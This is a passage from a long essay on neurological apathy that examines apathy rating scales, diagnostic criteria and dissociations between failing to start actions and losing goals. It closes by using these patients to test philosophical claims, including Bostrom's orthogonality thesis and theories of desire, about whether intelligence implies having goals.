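| Sustaining | The line is busy and he doesn't try again | Cognitive, or auto-activation deficit |
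| Learning | A happy call does nothing to make the next one more likely | Emotional-affective |

Option generation is the least studied of these. Ang, Manohar and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine Modulates Option Generation for Behavior*, measured it by asking people to draw as many different paths as they could between two points in a fixed time. The task is relevant here because formulas for subjective value assume the options already exist. The professor who reported no thoughts between questions may have had no options to compare.

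The two schemes differ on anatomy. Levy and Dubois expect each form to follow damage to its own loop between the frontal lobes and basal ganglia. *The anatomy of apathy* places all the stages in one network centred on the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum, and reports that these regions recur in brain scans of apathetic people with Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and stroke. However, the review treated apathy as one general condition, and pooling patients with different forms could hide differences between them, which weakens the support for a single network. A study of 240 people with early Huntington's disease or the gene for it also found no link between apathy and brain structure, though few of them were very apathetic.

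The two accounts also differ over persistence. On the stage account, some apathetic patients should give up on a task sooner than other people. But in the 2022 study *The effect of apathy and compulsivity on planning and stopping*, participants could keep searching for a better option, and the longer those with more apathy symptoms had already searched, the more likely they were to continue, beyond what the possible gains justified. Levy and Dubois could call this cognitive inertia, a failure to switch. The stage account can explain it as a failure to compare the current activity with the alternatives. It then has to allow for both too little persistence and too much.

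The disagreement most relevant to Ruth is whether starting an action is separate from valuing its goal. Levy and Dubois leave room for a distinct self-activation function, whereas Manohar (2017), in *Apathy in neurological disease*, describes apathy as an inability to overcome the costs of acting. Two experiments suggest that starting does have a cost. In *Dissociating self-generated volition from externally-generated motivation*, people needed a larger reward to begin a physical or mental effort on their own than when something external prompted it. *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy* reports that how long people take to act unprompted depends on opportunity cost, the value of what they forgo.

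If starting an action takes effort, prompting may work by reducing that effort, which may be very high for Ruth. A large enough reward should then get her out of the chair without her husband prompting her, whereas no reward would do so if she has lost a separate trigger for action.

### A change of goals or a change of price

A fall in r is a partial loss of goal content, because a book or a visit matters less to the person than it did. A rise in k leaves the value of the book unchanged but makes the effort of reading it count for more, so the person may still want to read it but not think it worth the effort.

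Avoiding effort is itself a goal, so someone whose k has doubled has changed in what she is disposed to pursue, because she cares more about resting. But she has gained a stronger preference and lost none, which makes her even less like Paul. Whichever weight has shifted, only someone with goals can judge that something is "not worth the effort". A person who refuses a penny for a squeeze and accepts 15 pence is comparing outcomes and choosing the better one, while someone to whom nothing mattered would have no reason to distinguish the offers.

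It may still be impossible to tell which weight has changed in a particular patient. The woman who gave up reading, for example, would behave the same way in either case. Her laughter and her pleasure in the cinema suggest r has not collapsed, but they don't show that it is as high as it was.

### From mild apathy to severe inertia

The apathetic patients in the apple experiment were far from Ruth's condition. They averaged –15.7 on a scale from –36 to 36, where a score above –22 counts as apathetic. They agreed to two morning sessions, one of them without their medication, and their choices depended on the reward in each offer. The task also prompted them 180 times a session, so it could not detect a failure to act without prompting. Le Heron (2025), who also explains apathy in Parkinson's disease as disordered decision making about value, acknowledges that current accounts leave important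 clinical problems unexplained.

Milder and severe cases may lie on a continuum. The ventral striatum and anterior cingulate cortex belong to the same wider circuits as the regions damaged in severe cases, and with a high enough k or fixed penalty, the formula predicts that a person would stay in a chair all day. Within the Parkinson's group, patients who accepted fewer offers tended to score worse on the questions about daily activity and the need for prompting (r = 0.37).

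But severe cases differ in kind in two ways. Apathetic Parkinson's patients worked for money when the reward was large enough, whereas the patients with auto-activation deficit who were tested on a grip task did not squeeze harder for larger sums. Giving effort too much weight doesn't explain why larger sums made no difference. Dopamine drugs also left the apathetic pattern of choices unchanged in Parkinson's disease but restored patient KD's response to reward.

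The behavior of the man who sank in his swimming pool is even harder to explain by the effort required. He would have had to find effort extraordinarily aversive to judge that a few kicks were not worth his life. He also made the effort only once help was coming, when he needed it less.

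## Whether apathy scales can tell a failure to start from a loss of goals

Few clinics can measure how money changes the speed of a person's eye movements, so most assess apathy with questionnaires and structured interviews. Many of these give separate scores for initiative, interest and emotion. If those scores measured what their names suggest, Ruth would do badly only on initiative and Paul mainly on interest and emotion, and a doctor could distinguish their conditions in one appointment.

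### What the scales contain

Researchers mostly use six scales, which Dickson and Husain and de Noreña-Martínez and colleagues describe.

| Scale | Questions | Who answers | Intended parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apathy Evaluation Scale (Marin) | 18 | Patient, caregiver or clinician | Behaviour, cognition (mainly interest), emotion |
| Apathy Scale (Starkstein) | 14 | Patient or caregiver | A shortened version of Marin's scale, usually scored as one total |
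| Apathy Inventory | 3 | Patient and caregiver | Initiative, interest, emotional blunting |
| Lille Apathy Rating Scale | 33 | Patient or caregiver | Nine areas, grouped into intellectual curiosity, action initiation, emotion and self-awareness |
| Dimensional Apathy Scale | 24 | Patient or caregiver | Initiation, executive, emotional |
| Apathy Motivation Index | 18 | Patient or caregiver | Behavioural activation, social motivation, emotional sensitivity |

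A single total can hide the difference between Ruth and Paul. Each question on Starkstein's scale is scored from 0 to 3, with more points for more apathy. Two of the questions are "Does anything interest you?" and "Do you need a push to get started on things?" Ruth would answer "a lot" to both, which gives her 0 points for interest and 3 for needing a push. Paul would answer "not at all" to the first question and get 3 points. He might also say that he doesn't need a push, because he isn't trying to start anything, and get 0. If their other 12 answers added up to the same number, their totals would be identical. Paul's wife, who has to push him all day, would give him 3 points for needing a push, so his total also depends on who fills in the form.

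Researchers usually count 14 points or more as apathy. According to de Noreña-Martínez and colleagues, this cut-off identifies 66% of apathetic patients and misclassifies none of the others. The validation they describe compared the scale with a neurologist's judgement of 12 patients, six apathetic and six not. The neurologist did not judge why patients were apathetic, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the scale can distinguish Ruth from Paul.

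Separate scores should help if each question counts towards the right one. Radakovic and Abrahams (2014), in *Developing a new apathy measurement scale*, based the Dimensional Apathy Scale on Levy and Dubois's three forms of apathy. Its initiation score includes "I set goals for myself", but someone who sets no goals may have lost goal content, so Paul could get a raised initiation score with no trouble starting. "I need a bit of encouragement to get things started" describes Ruth almost exactly, but it counts towards the executive score, along with questions about planning and concentration. She could therefore get a raised executive score even if she has no trouble planning.

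*Distinct Subtypes of Apathy Revealed by the Apathy Motivation Index* introduced the newest of the six scales because no validated measure of apathy existed for healthy people. Klar, Ang and colleagues (2021) later added a caregiver version in *Assessment of apathy in neurological patients using the Apathy Motivation Index*. Some of the index's behavioural questions come closer to isolating initiation. "When I decide to do something, I am able to make an effort easily", for example, assumes that the person has already chosen a goal. But the index has no section on interest. Its emotional questions include "I feel bad when I hear an acquaintance has an accident or illness", and a person who doesn't feel bad may still want many things for himself.

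### What factor analysis can show

Researchers use factor analysis to check whether the parts of a scale measure different things. They put all the questions to many people and look for answers that rise and fall together. If the people who report little interest are also the ones who need a push, the questions about interest and needing a push probably reflect one factor, a single underlying quantity. If many people report little interest but need no push, and many others report the reverse, the analysis will produce two factors. Factors can correlate with each other. A correlation of 0 means they are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means researchers cannot use the data to distinguish them.

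The results describe how people differ from one another, not what can break down in one person. If a tailor's customers with long arms also tend to have long legs, a factor analysis of their measurements would produce one factor, overall size, even though a person can lose an arm and keep both legs. Similarly, interest and initiative could be separate abilities that most brain diseases damage together, so a single factor would not rule out patients like Ruth.

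### Whether interest separates from initiative

Marin sorted the questions on his scale into eight about cognition, five about behaviour, two about emotion and three about apathy in general. When he tested it on 123 people, including patients with Alzheimer's disease, stroke and depression, the answers did not fall into these groups. Dickson and Husain report that one general factor accounted for 32–53% of the variation, depending on who answered. Another factor, which accounted for 5–10%, reflected interest or curiosity.

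Later analyses of other scales also did not clearly separate interest from initiative. In Parkinson's disease, the questions on Starkstein's scale formed one factor that combined interest, plans, effort and energy, and another for indifference. The Lille scale produced separate factors for curiosity and for starting actions, but they correlated at 0.66 in the original study and 0.51 in a later one. The questions in each factor also changed between studies. In a Spanish version, also tested in Parkinson's disease, the questions about initiative joined the curiosity factor. In schizophrenia, the questions grouped differently again.

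A high correlation matters because the evidence for a patient like Ruth would be a gap between her two scores. Suppose that 80% of the variation in each score reflects real differences between people, a reliability of 0.8, and that the scores correlate at 0.65. The reliability of the gap is then

(0.8 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.43.

More than half of the variation in the gap between interest and initiative scores would be measurement error, so a patient who scored well on interest and badly on initiative might just have answered a few questions carelessly.

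Dickson and Husain conclude that the evidence supports behavioural and emotional dimensions of apathy, but that the case for a separate cognitive dimension is weak. They partly blame the wording of the questions. Marin's scale has "S/he is interested in things" under cognition and "S/he spends time doing things that interest her/him" under behaviour. A wife whose husband never opens a book cannot easily tell whether he is still interested in reading. Redefining cognitive apathy as poor executive function, as Levy and Dubois did, makes it easier to measure. But poor executive function and apathy can each occur without the other, so the Dimensional Apathy Scale could label someone apathetic just because he plans badly.

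Defenders of the dimensions reply that the competing schemes overlap more than their names suggest. Radakovic and Abrahams reduce them to initiation, executive and emotional apathy, and propose that self-awareness affects all three. Their scale also finds more cases of initiation or executive apathy in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease than Marin's does, but this doesn't show that the types are distinct or that the extra cases are real.

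The largest study to support separate dimensions, which Husain co-authored, is *The social dimension of apathy* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026). In it, 479 healthy adults answered all 60 questions from Marin's scale, the Dimensional Apathy Scale and the Apathy Motivation Index. Their answers produced five factors: behavioural, cognitive, social, emotional and executive. The behavioural factor reflected self-started action and the cognitive factor reflected interest and wanting, which is close to the distinction between initiation and goal content. These two factors correlated at 0.59.

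However, one of the items that define the interest factor is "I spend time doing things that interest me", which Marin had counted as behaviour. Ruth spends no time on the roses she cares about, so she would have to disagree, and she would seem to have lost interest.

Zhao and colleagues also did not test this separation in patients, because their 1,154 patients with neurological conditions answered only the Apathy Motivation Index, which has no section on interest. After the researchers removed three of the 18 questions, the index's behavioural, social and emotional factors fitted the patients' answers acceptably and correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.77. This is good evidence that withdrawing from people is partly distinct from doing less in general, which was the study's main question. But the researchers analysed all the patients together, and nearly half had Parkinson's disease,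 so the result may not hold in every condition. Evidence that a questionnaire can separate interest from initiative still comes mainly from healthy people, who have presumably lost neither.

### What patients and caregivers can know

Asking a patient about his interests also prompts him. The question may remind him of something he hasn't thought about all day, and he may truthfully say that he would enjoy it. His answer would be some evidence that he has kept his goals, but it would not show that he never thinks of them on his own. An interviewer could also mistake a failure to start for a loss of goals. A patient with auto-activation deficit who reports an empty mind may say that nothing interests him because nothing comes to mind when he is asked. Even the articulate woman who had given up sewing could not say whether she wanted to take it up again.

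Caregivers can see whether a patient acts, but they have to infer what the patient wants. *Self- versus caregiver-reported apathy across neurological disorders* (2025) compared patients' and caregivers' ratings of apathy in 335 patients, using matching versions of the Apathy Motivation Index. Caregivers reported more apathy than patients in every condition, and patients' ratings accounted for only 14.1% of the variation in caregivers' ratings. The gap was largest in conditions that impair insight, such as the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia.

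A smaller study of that disease shows that patients' own ratings may reveal little. In *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates*, patients rated themselves no more apathetic than healthy people did, although their caregivers reported large changes. For self-started behaviour, healthy people's ratings agreed well with those of someone who knew them (r = 0.71), but in the behavioural variant the correlation was only 0.17 and not significant.

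Such a gap could come from a problem like Ruth's, since Ruth would say that she cares about her garden and her husband would say that she does nothing. In a study of 80 people with multiple sclerosis, *The associations between caregivers' psychological characteristics and patients' apathy symptoms*, patients and caregivers disagreed most about self-started behaviour, which is consistent with this explanation. But a patient who has lost interest without noticing, or who has forgotten that he spent yesterday in a chair, would produce the same gap. In the study of 335 patients, poor memory and fluency helped to explain caregivers' ratings, which is a reason to take both possibilities seriously.

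### Whether the scores follow damage and test results

If the subscales measure different losses, they should be related to damage in different places, and there is some evidence that they are. In *Disentangling Clinical Profiles of Apathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, Wei and colleagues had caregivers of patients with frontotemporal dementia or Alzheimer's disease fill in the Dimensional Apathy Scale. Emotional apathy was associated with loss of tissue in the ventral prefrontal cortex, and initiation apathy with loss in the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. Executive apathy was associated with loss in the dorsolateral cortex, as Levy and Dubois would expect, but also in the orbitofrontal cortex, which they associate with emotion. Using a computer test of motivation, planning and initiation, Massimo and colleagues found a similar division in frontotemporal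 dementia.

This is the best evidence that subscales contain information that is lost in a total score. But it consists of correlations across groups of patients whose diseases damage several regions at once. The initiation score also includes goal-setting, so its link with the medial frontal lobe doesn't show that damage there affects only the ability to start actions.

For Parkinson's disease, *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Dickson and Husain. The review finds strong support for cognitive apathy, mixed results for emotional apathy and no good evidence for an auto-activation dimension. But the support for cognitive apathy is mostly a correlation between higher overall apathy scores and worse performance on tests of memory and executive function, which some studies did not find. This correlation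 could arise because apathy and thinking both get worse as the disease advances, so it is not evidence of a separate form of apathy. The review's table lists two studies of auto-activation, one comparing apathy across movement disorders and the other relating it to unsteady posture. Neither compared what patients did with and without prompting, so they could not have detected an auto-activation deficit.

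### The diagnostic criteria

Expert panels have also divided apathy in different ways. Criteria from 2009 required a loss of motivation with symptoms in at least two of three areas: behaviour, cognition and emotion. The 2018 criteria merged behaviour and cognition into one area and added social interaction. In 2021, a panel wrote criteria for apathy in neurocognitive disorders, such as dementia, that separate diminished initiative from diminished interest and include diminished emotional expression or responsiveness as a third area.

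The panel surveyed 143 experts. Zhao and colleagues report that 85.7% agreed with a separate behavioural area, 86.4% with a cognitive one and 94.4% with an emotional one. Only 59.4% thought loss of social activity should be independent, so the panel left it out. These percentages measure agreement among specialists and are not evidence that the areas correspond to separate losses.

Ruth's case seems to require separating initiative from interest, but a diagnosis still requires losses in two of the three areas. She has lost initiative, but her interests and emotional responses are intact. Read strictly, the criteria exclude Ruth, who met the 2018 version, but still include Paul.

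The 2021 criteria list "less persistence in maintaining or completing tasks or activities" under diminished interest. Ruth stops pruning after one bush, so a clinician might diagnose her on the basis of a loss of interest that she doesn't have. A drug trial that recruited patients by these criteria would therefore either leave out people like her or include them under the wrong description.

### The filmed waiting room

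Because questionnaire answers and behaviour can differ so much, a group in Paris observes patients directly. It developed the furnished room in which patients with frontotemporal dementia explored little of their own accord. *Disentangling Clinical Profiles of Apathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* used the same method with 20 patients and 16 healthy people. Each person spent seven minutes alone in what looked like a waiting room, free to do anything. In a later ten-minute phase, the experimenter asked them to fill in a very easy questionnaire that they could answer only by exploring the room. Cameras recorded their behaviour, and a hip sensor measured their movement.

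The researchers used Dimensional Apathy Scale scores to sort the patients into three groups, then compared the groups' behaviour and brain scans.

| | Reversible apathy | Non-reversible apathy | Non-reversible apathy with poor executive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Average on Starkstein's scale (14 or more counts as apathetic) | 18.0 | 12.0 | 14.7 |
| Average on the Dimensional Apathy Scale (0–72) | 39.5 | 16.4 | 30.0 |
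| Improvement with guidance | Larger | Smaller | Smaller |
| Loss of brain tissue | Least, on the right side | More, on both sides | Most, on both sides |

The five patients with non-reversible apathy and no marked executive problems rated themselves as less apathetic than healthy people rated themselves, whose average score on the Dimensional Apathy Scale was 19.6. Most doctors would have concluded from questionnaires alone that these patients had no apathy. But a measure that combined questionnaires with filmed behaviour showed similar levels of apathy in all three groups. The researchers suspect that the five patients were unaware of their condition, which is plausible because they had lost more frontal tissue than the patients who reported the most apathy.

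The evidence for a contrast between reversible and non-reversible apathy is weaker. The measure of improvement with guidance combined behavioural measures with initiation and emotional scores from the Dimensional Apathy Scale. The researchers had used the same scores to form the groups, so the groups were partly bound to differ on this measure. The share of the guided phase that patients spent on the questionnaire task avoids this problem, and it was relatively high in the reversible group. But it did not differ between patients and healthy people, apparently because healthy people both concentrated better and finished sooner.

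Like Ruth, the patients with reversible apathy become active when someone guides them, and the researchers compare them with people who have auto-activation deficit. But these patients also reported the most emotional apathy, and the researchers suggest that the patients' brain damage disturbs how they value things around them. If so, guidance helped people who had lost the ability to start and also valued their goals less.

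The same paper cites an observation by Ducharme and colleagues that would matter more for the double dissociation. Some patients with frontotemporal dementia say that their motivation is intact but do little, while others express striking indifference and still carry out tasks. The indifferent patients may be able to start things even though outcomes no longer matter to them. Showing this would require evidence that they start the tasks without being asked and that their indifference is evident in more than what they say.

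### What a better test would need

To distinguish a failure to start from a loss of goals, researchers need to measure three things in the same patient: what he does unprompted, what he does when prompted, and how much different outcomes matter to him. The gain-and-value model illustrates that researchers cannot infer the third from the other two.

The waiting room could provide all three with a few changes. Suppose the researchers leave a gardening magazine and a motoring magazine within equally easy reach, and swap their positions between visits. They film the patient alone, as before. Then the experimenter gives a prompt that contains no goal, such as "You can do whatever you like in here." Finally, she repeatedly shows him pairs of magazines and asks which he prefers. She also records his face and pupils when he receives one without having to do anything.

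Ruth should leave both magazines alone at first, pick up the gardening one after the prompt, choose it consistently and look pleased to get it. Paul might also pick one up after the prompt, but he would be as likely to choose the motoring magazine, and getting either would hardly affect him. Someone who looked through the magazines unprompted but showed no steady preference and no reaction to getting one would be a better candidate than patient EVR for the missing half of the double dissociation. The researchers would need to ask the family about the patient's earlier tastes to check that any indifference was new.

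The direct choices are necessary because a prompt without a goal may be too weak to rouse the most severely inert patients. The test would also have to give the same result on different days before a doctor could rely on it for an individual patient. The Paris protocol already takes two days and excludes patients with more advanced dementia.

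## What each loss shows about whether intelligence implies goals

Suppose a patient behaved in the magazine test as Paul should, choosing between the magazines at random and showing no pleasure at getting either one, and still scored well on a test of fluid intelligence. He would look like an intelligent man without goals. "Intelligence implies having goals" can mean at least four things, and he would be a counterexample to only some of them.

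| Claim | An intelligent being... | A counterexample would be an intelligent person... |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | acts without prompting | who does nothing of his own accord |
| Caring | has something it ultimately cares about | to whom no outcome matters for its own sake |
| Coherence | has ends that fit together | whose preferences contradict one another |
| Pursuit | can pursue an end once someone gives it one | who cannot act on a goal he has understood |

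The word "ultimately" excludes things a person wants only as a means. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) defines final goals as those an agent values in their own right. If someone buys shears only to prune his roses, getting the shears is an instrumental goal. Wanting the roses to flourish is a final goal if he has no further reason for it.

Each claim can also be about what is necessarily true or what is usually true. One clear counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, Roskies (2003) used patients with brain damage as counterexamples to the view that moral beliefs motivate people by their nature. She argued that this view is false unless it is weakened until the patients no longer contradict it, and that the weakened view is not interesting.

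A few unusual patients cannot refute the claim that intelligence usually comes with goals. In the 1998 study of degenerative brain diseases, more apathetic patients tended to have lower cognitive scores. That fits a general link between intelligence and goals, although a spreading disease could produce the same pattern by damaging both. Even if the two usually occur together in people, they may not in other kinds of mind.

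### Any goal is different from no goal

The orthogonality thesis, the best-known thesis about intelligence and goals, leaves open whether an intelligent being could have no goals. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent could be intelligent to nearly any degree and still have "more or less any final goal." He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could have a lot of this skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on one island. He allowed some exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

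Bostrom pictured intelligence and motivation as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at every point. Every agent on the graph has some goal, so the graph leaves open whether an intelligent agent could have no goal at all.

Arguments about the orthogonality thesis tend to start from an agent that already has a goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, deciding whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would have reason to refuse because it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result. This argument does not apply to a machine with no goal, which would have no such reason.

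Total indifference could arguably count as a final goal. In decision theory, a utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A function that gives every outcome a 5 formally ranks them all as equal. It is unclear whether Bostrom's "more or less any" final goal includes this ranking. Even if it does, his examples involve agents that want something, so showing that an intelligent being could be indifferent to everything would need a separate argument.

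The patients offer little support for orthogonality. Their goals become weaker or less stable, but they don't acquire strange new ones. The closest case to Bostrom's sand-counting AI is Laplane's patient who had to count until he reached a multiple of nine, but it isn't clear that a compulsion is a goal.

Bostrom also discusses David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a being with beliefs but no desires might exist, but it would do nothing. It is less clear whether such a being could think, because working through a problem is also an action.

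### What lost initiation refutes

People with auto-activation deficit are strong evidence against the claim that an intelligent being must act without prompting. LD's reasoning score was average when he did very little on his own, and Laplane's first patient played high-level bridge once someone got him started. A defender of the claim could reply that these patients still did some things, since the professor kept up some of his teaching and another man counted ceiling tiles. But if intelligence guarantees no more self-started activity than that, the claim is too weak to be interesting, as in Roskies's dilemma.

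How long someone can live without initiating action depends on whether other people care for them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* distinguishes a strong form of orthogonality, in which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak form, in which each pairing is possible in some environment. The same distinction applies to intelligence without initiation. The retired police officer went more than a day without food and did not ask for any. A man like him could live for years if his family brought him meals, but he might starve if he lived alone. The patients therefore refute the claim that intelligence must come with initiation, but not the claim that it tends to, because an animal with the same deficit and nobody to feed it would soon die.

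Ruth's inertia is not evidence against the claim about caring if a wish that never leads her to act is still a goal. Some theories of desire make it doubtful that such a wish is a goal.

### Can a goal move nobody?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. In Michael Smith's version, the person is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring it about. A disposition can exist without showing itself, just as sugar is soluble even in a dry cupboard. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, uses this to explain how a sleeping person can have desires, and how someone can want a thing but not act on it because she wants something else more.

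Whether Ruth is disposed to prune her roses depends on what counts as a trigger. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, argues that if any trigger is allowed, the theory becomes absurd. Gandhi would have been disposed to commit mass murder, because he would have tried to if he had come to believe that it was desirable and that the conditions were right. Milligan therefore excludes triggers that change a person's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or which actions would help. He counts a disposition to try as a disposition to act, so a paralysed person can still be disposed to act.

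By these rules, Ruth wants to prune her roses. When her husband hands her the shears, she already believes that the roses need cutting back and knows how to do it. The difficulty is that Paul might also prune when his wife hands him the shears. A defender of the theory could answer that Paul is disposed to do what his wife asks, not to look after roses. This difference could show if each spouse asked for something harmful, such as cutting a healthy bush down to the roots in midsummer, because Ruth should object while Paul should do it.

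It is hard to believe that only unprompted action shows desire, since a man may go to a film he has been wanting to see only because a friend suggests it. If a stricter theorist did count only unprompted action, Ruth would have no desire to prune, and her case would be evidence against the claim about caring as well as the one about starting.

The philosopher Galen Strawson rejected any link between desire and action. In *Mental Reality* (1994), he imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures "rooted to the ground, profoundly interested in the local weather" (quoted in *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, 2018). They have thoughts, emotions and desires, but they cannot act and have no disposition to do so. Strawson tied desire to pleasure and displeasure instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his argument might also apply to real people who have lost their dispositions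 to act through neurological injury.

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reply that the Weather Watchers have no desires, because a person can desire something only if she doesn't regard every possible action as useless for getting it. *On Desire 2018* takes a position in between, accepting that the Weather Watchers could have desires but finding no reason to attribute any to them, since we use desires to explain what people do. Ruth is an easier case on both views. She knows that pruning would help the roses, and her husband has plenty of reason to think she cares, because she talks about the garden and gets upset about her sister.

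Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that wanting does not require a disposition to act, but he doesn't see why it should require pleasure either. He imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who note whether the weather meets their standards and feel nothing either way. In his view, to want something is to have the attitude a person could express by saying "Let it be the case." A cleaner wants to empty the bin in this sense, even though he is only following a standard his boss set and doesn't look forward to it. The professor who got up each morning because he thought he ought to also wanted to get up in this sense, though on a theory based on pleasure it is doubtful that he did.

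### Desire as a way of learning

Timothy Schroeder proposed another account of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The three faces are action, pleasure and reward, and he argued that only reward is essential. He used "reward" as experimental psychologists do, to mean whatever makes a creature more likely to repeat what it has just done. On his account, a person desires something if she uses representations of it to drive this kind of learning.

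According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder thinks that representations in the cortex, including the orbitofrontal cortex, send signals to dopamine cells in the midbrain. Those cells release dopamine widely, which strengthens recent behaviour, helps to select the next action in the striatum and normally causes pleasure. On his view, if hearing from her daughter has this effect on a woman's learning, the woman desires to hear from her, even if the woman never phones and feels nothing when the phone rings. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly later defended the same view, according to the journal's review of *In Praise of Desire*.

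Schroeder's main argument against the action theory is that people can want things no action could achieve, such as never to have been born. Behme, in a review of *Three Faces of Desire*, replies that these may be wishes, which a theory of desire proper need not cover. Schroeder's own theory also has odd implications, such as that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them, missing them or doing anything to get them. Another objection, from the Notre Dame review, is that dopamine is not a clean signal of satisfied desire, since it also responds to novelty and uncertainty, and about 14% of midbrain dopamine cells respond to unpleasant things such as pain.

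Neuroscientists have not settled which theory is right. Voluntary action normally requires dopamine release, but philosophers have interpreted that release as pleasure, as a change in how well a person's desires seem to be satisfied, and as a judgement about what is best to do (Schroeder 2016, *The Causal Map and Moral Psychology*). According to *Moral judgment and motivation* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the brain's reward system appears to be both essential for normal motivation and the seat of our ultimate desires. If so, some injuries could remove both a desire and the motivation to act on it.

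### One patient, several verdicts

KD, the man with pallidal strokes, had been a music enthusiast but "couldn't be bothered" to set up his music system. Whether he counts as having wanted to listen to music during the months before he took levodopa depends on the theory of desire. The table includes one further theory, T. M. Scanlon's, which is based on attention. On his view, a person desires something if the thought of it keeps coming back to them in a favourable light.

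| Basis of desire | KD wanted music if... | Verdict before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Action (Smith) | he was disposed to do what he believed would get it | Yes, if a friend's prompt would have set him going for the music's sake; no, if only a drug could |
| Pleasure (Strawson) | he would have enjoyed hearing it and minded its absence | Unknown, because nobody reports putting a record on and watching him |
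| Attention (Scanlon) | the thought of it kept returning to him in a favourable light | Unknown, and doubtful if he rarely thought of anything unprompted |
| Setting a standard (Roughley) | his attitude was "Let there be music" | Perhaps, since he complained about the bother and not about music |
| Reward learning (Schroeder) | music could still drive his learning | Perhaps, since his dopamine supply seemed intact, though he didn't look faster at the side that paid |

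Levodopa makes the action theory harder to apply to KD. The drug probably didn't change his beliefs about music, so it would count as a trigger if we took Milligan's rule literally. But Milligan wanted the rule to separate a disposition someone already has from one he would acquire only after he had changed. That purpose is a reason not to count levodopa as a trigger, because a drug that alters the brain looks more like a change in KD than an occasion for him to act.

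*On Desire 2018* compares a desire to a magnetic field. If someone breaks a compass and later gets another, we assume that the field was there in between. Similarly, KD may have wanted music all along, if the strokes only stopped his desire from having its usual effects and levodopa restored those effects. But the strokes may instead have removed the desire itself, in which case levodopa restored it.

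Without the measurements that KD's doctors lacked, we therefore cannot use philosophical accounts of desire to determine whether he had lost his goals. Ruth's case is simpler because we know what she says and feels. She has a desire according to Smith, Strawson and Roughley. She may not meet Scanlon's condition, because the roses seldom come to mind unprompted, but he offered it as only one way of having a desire. So if a patient has lost only initiation, the case counts against the claim about starting but not against the claim about caring.

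### Whether an intelligent person must care about something

The best candidates for intelligence without caring are inert patients who also seemed indifferent. The police officer appeared equally satisfied with foods he used to like and foods he used to dislike, and the professor reported no liking or enthusiasm for anything he did. EVR is a weaker candidate because he started a business and a new relationship without anyone prompting him.

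None of these patients clearly lacked all final goals. The officer still seemed satisfied when he ate, and the professor still cared about doing what he ought to. The man who sank in his swimming pool came closer for a few seconds, because he understood that he was drowning and later said he just hadn't wanted to swim. But he came up when he saw his daughter, so something may still have mattered to him.

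These patients show that caring can fall a long way without an equal fall in measured intelligence, which counts against a close connection between the two. But weak goals may be enough to keep thinking going, so that it would fail only in someone who had no goals at all. In that case, we would expect the same pattern in patients who have lost most of their caring.

Someone who remained intelligent but to whom nothing mattered would be the decisive case, but would be hard to recognise because they might not bother to answer the examiner. People with akinetic mutism may not respond even to commands, so their intelligence can't be measured while the condition lasts. A patient who recovered might report that he had followed everything around him and cared about none of it. His report would be useful but not conclusive, since he could have forgotten what he felt or had few thoughts to remember.

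The patients therefore weaken but do not refute the claim that an intelligent being must care about something. They also provide no evidence that intelligent people often care about nothing, because complete indifference is hard to find even among patients with severe inertia.

### Whether an intelligent person's ends must be coherent

Even healthy people contradict the claim that intelligent beings must have fully coherent ends. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 5.7% of healthy people's choices formed cycles. Damage to the ventromedial cortex makes preferences less steady, and in the experiment with food, patients kept choosing a food they no longer enjoyed. EVR scored normally on intelligence tests but made poor decisions about his own life. The weaker claim fits the evidence much better, since even the ventromedial patients in the 2012 study chose in line with their own rankings about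 91% of the time.

Strange goals can be coherent. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain normally, except when it will happen on a future Tuesday. On Monday, he prefers agony on Tuesday to the mildest pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He can rank all his options at any moment, but the ranking depends on the day. Bostrom holds that such a man could be extremely good at reasoning about means and ends. The ventromedial patients may resemble him slightly, because their values seem to be consistent at each moment but to drift from one choice to the next.

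A person can also be coherent without caring about anything. Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes never contradicts himself, since every option ties with every other. If Paul had to choose, his random picks would often form cycles, but these would come from guessing, not from conflicting preferences.

At the other extreme, very incoherent choices make it difficult to say that a person cares about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that decision theorists can calculate how strongly someone wants each thing from a large enough set of consistent choices. The patients' preferences are far from completely incoherent. But if someone's preferences reversed completely every few seconds, their choices would be too inconsistent for this calculation, and an observer could no longer tell whether they had constantly changing goals or none.

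### Whether an intelligent person can always pursue a given end

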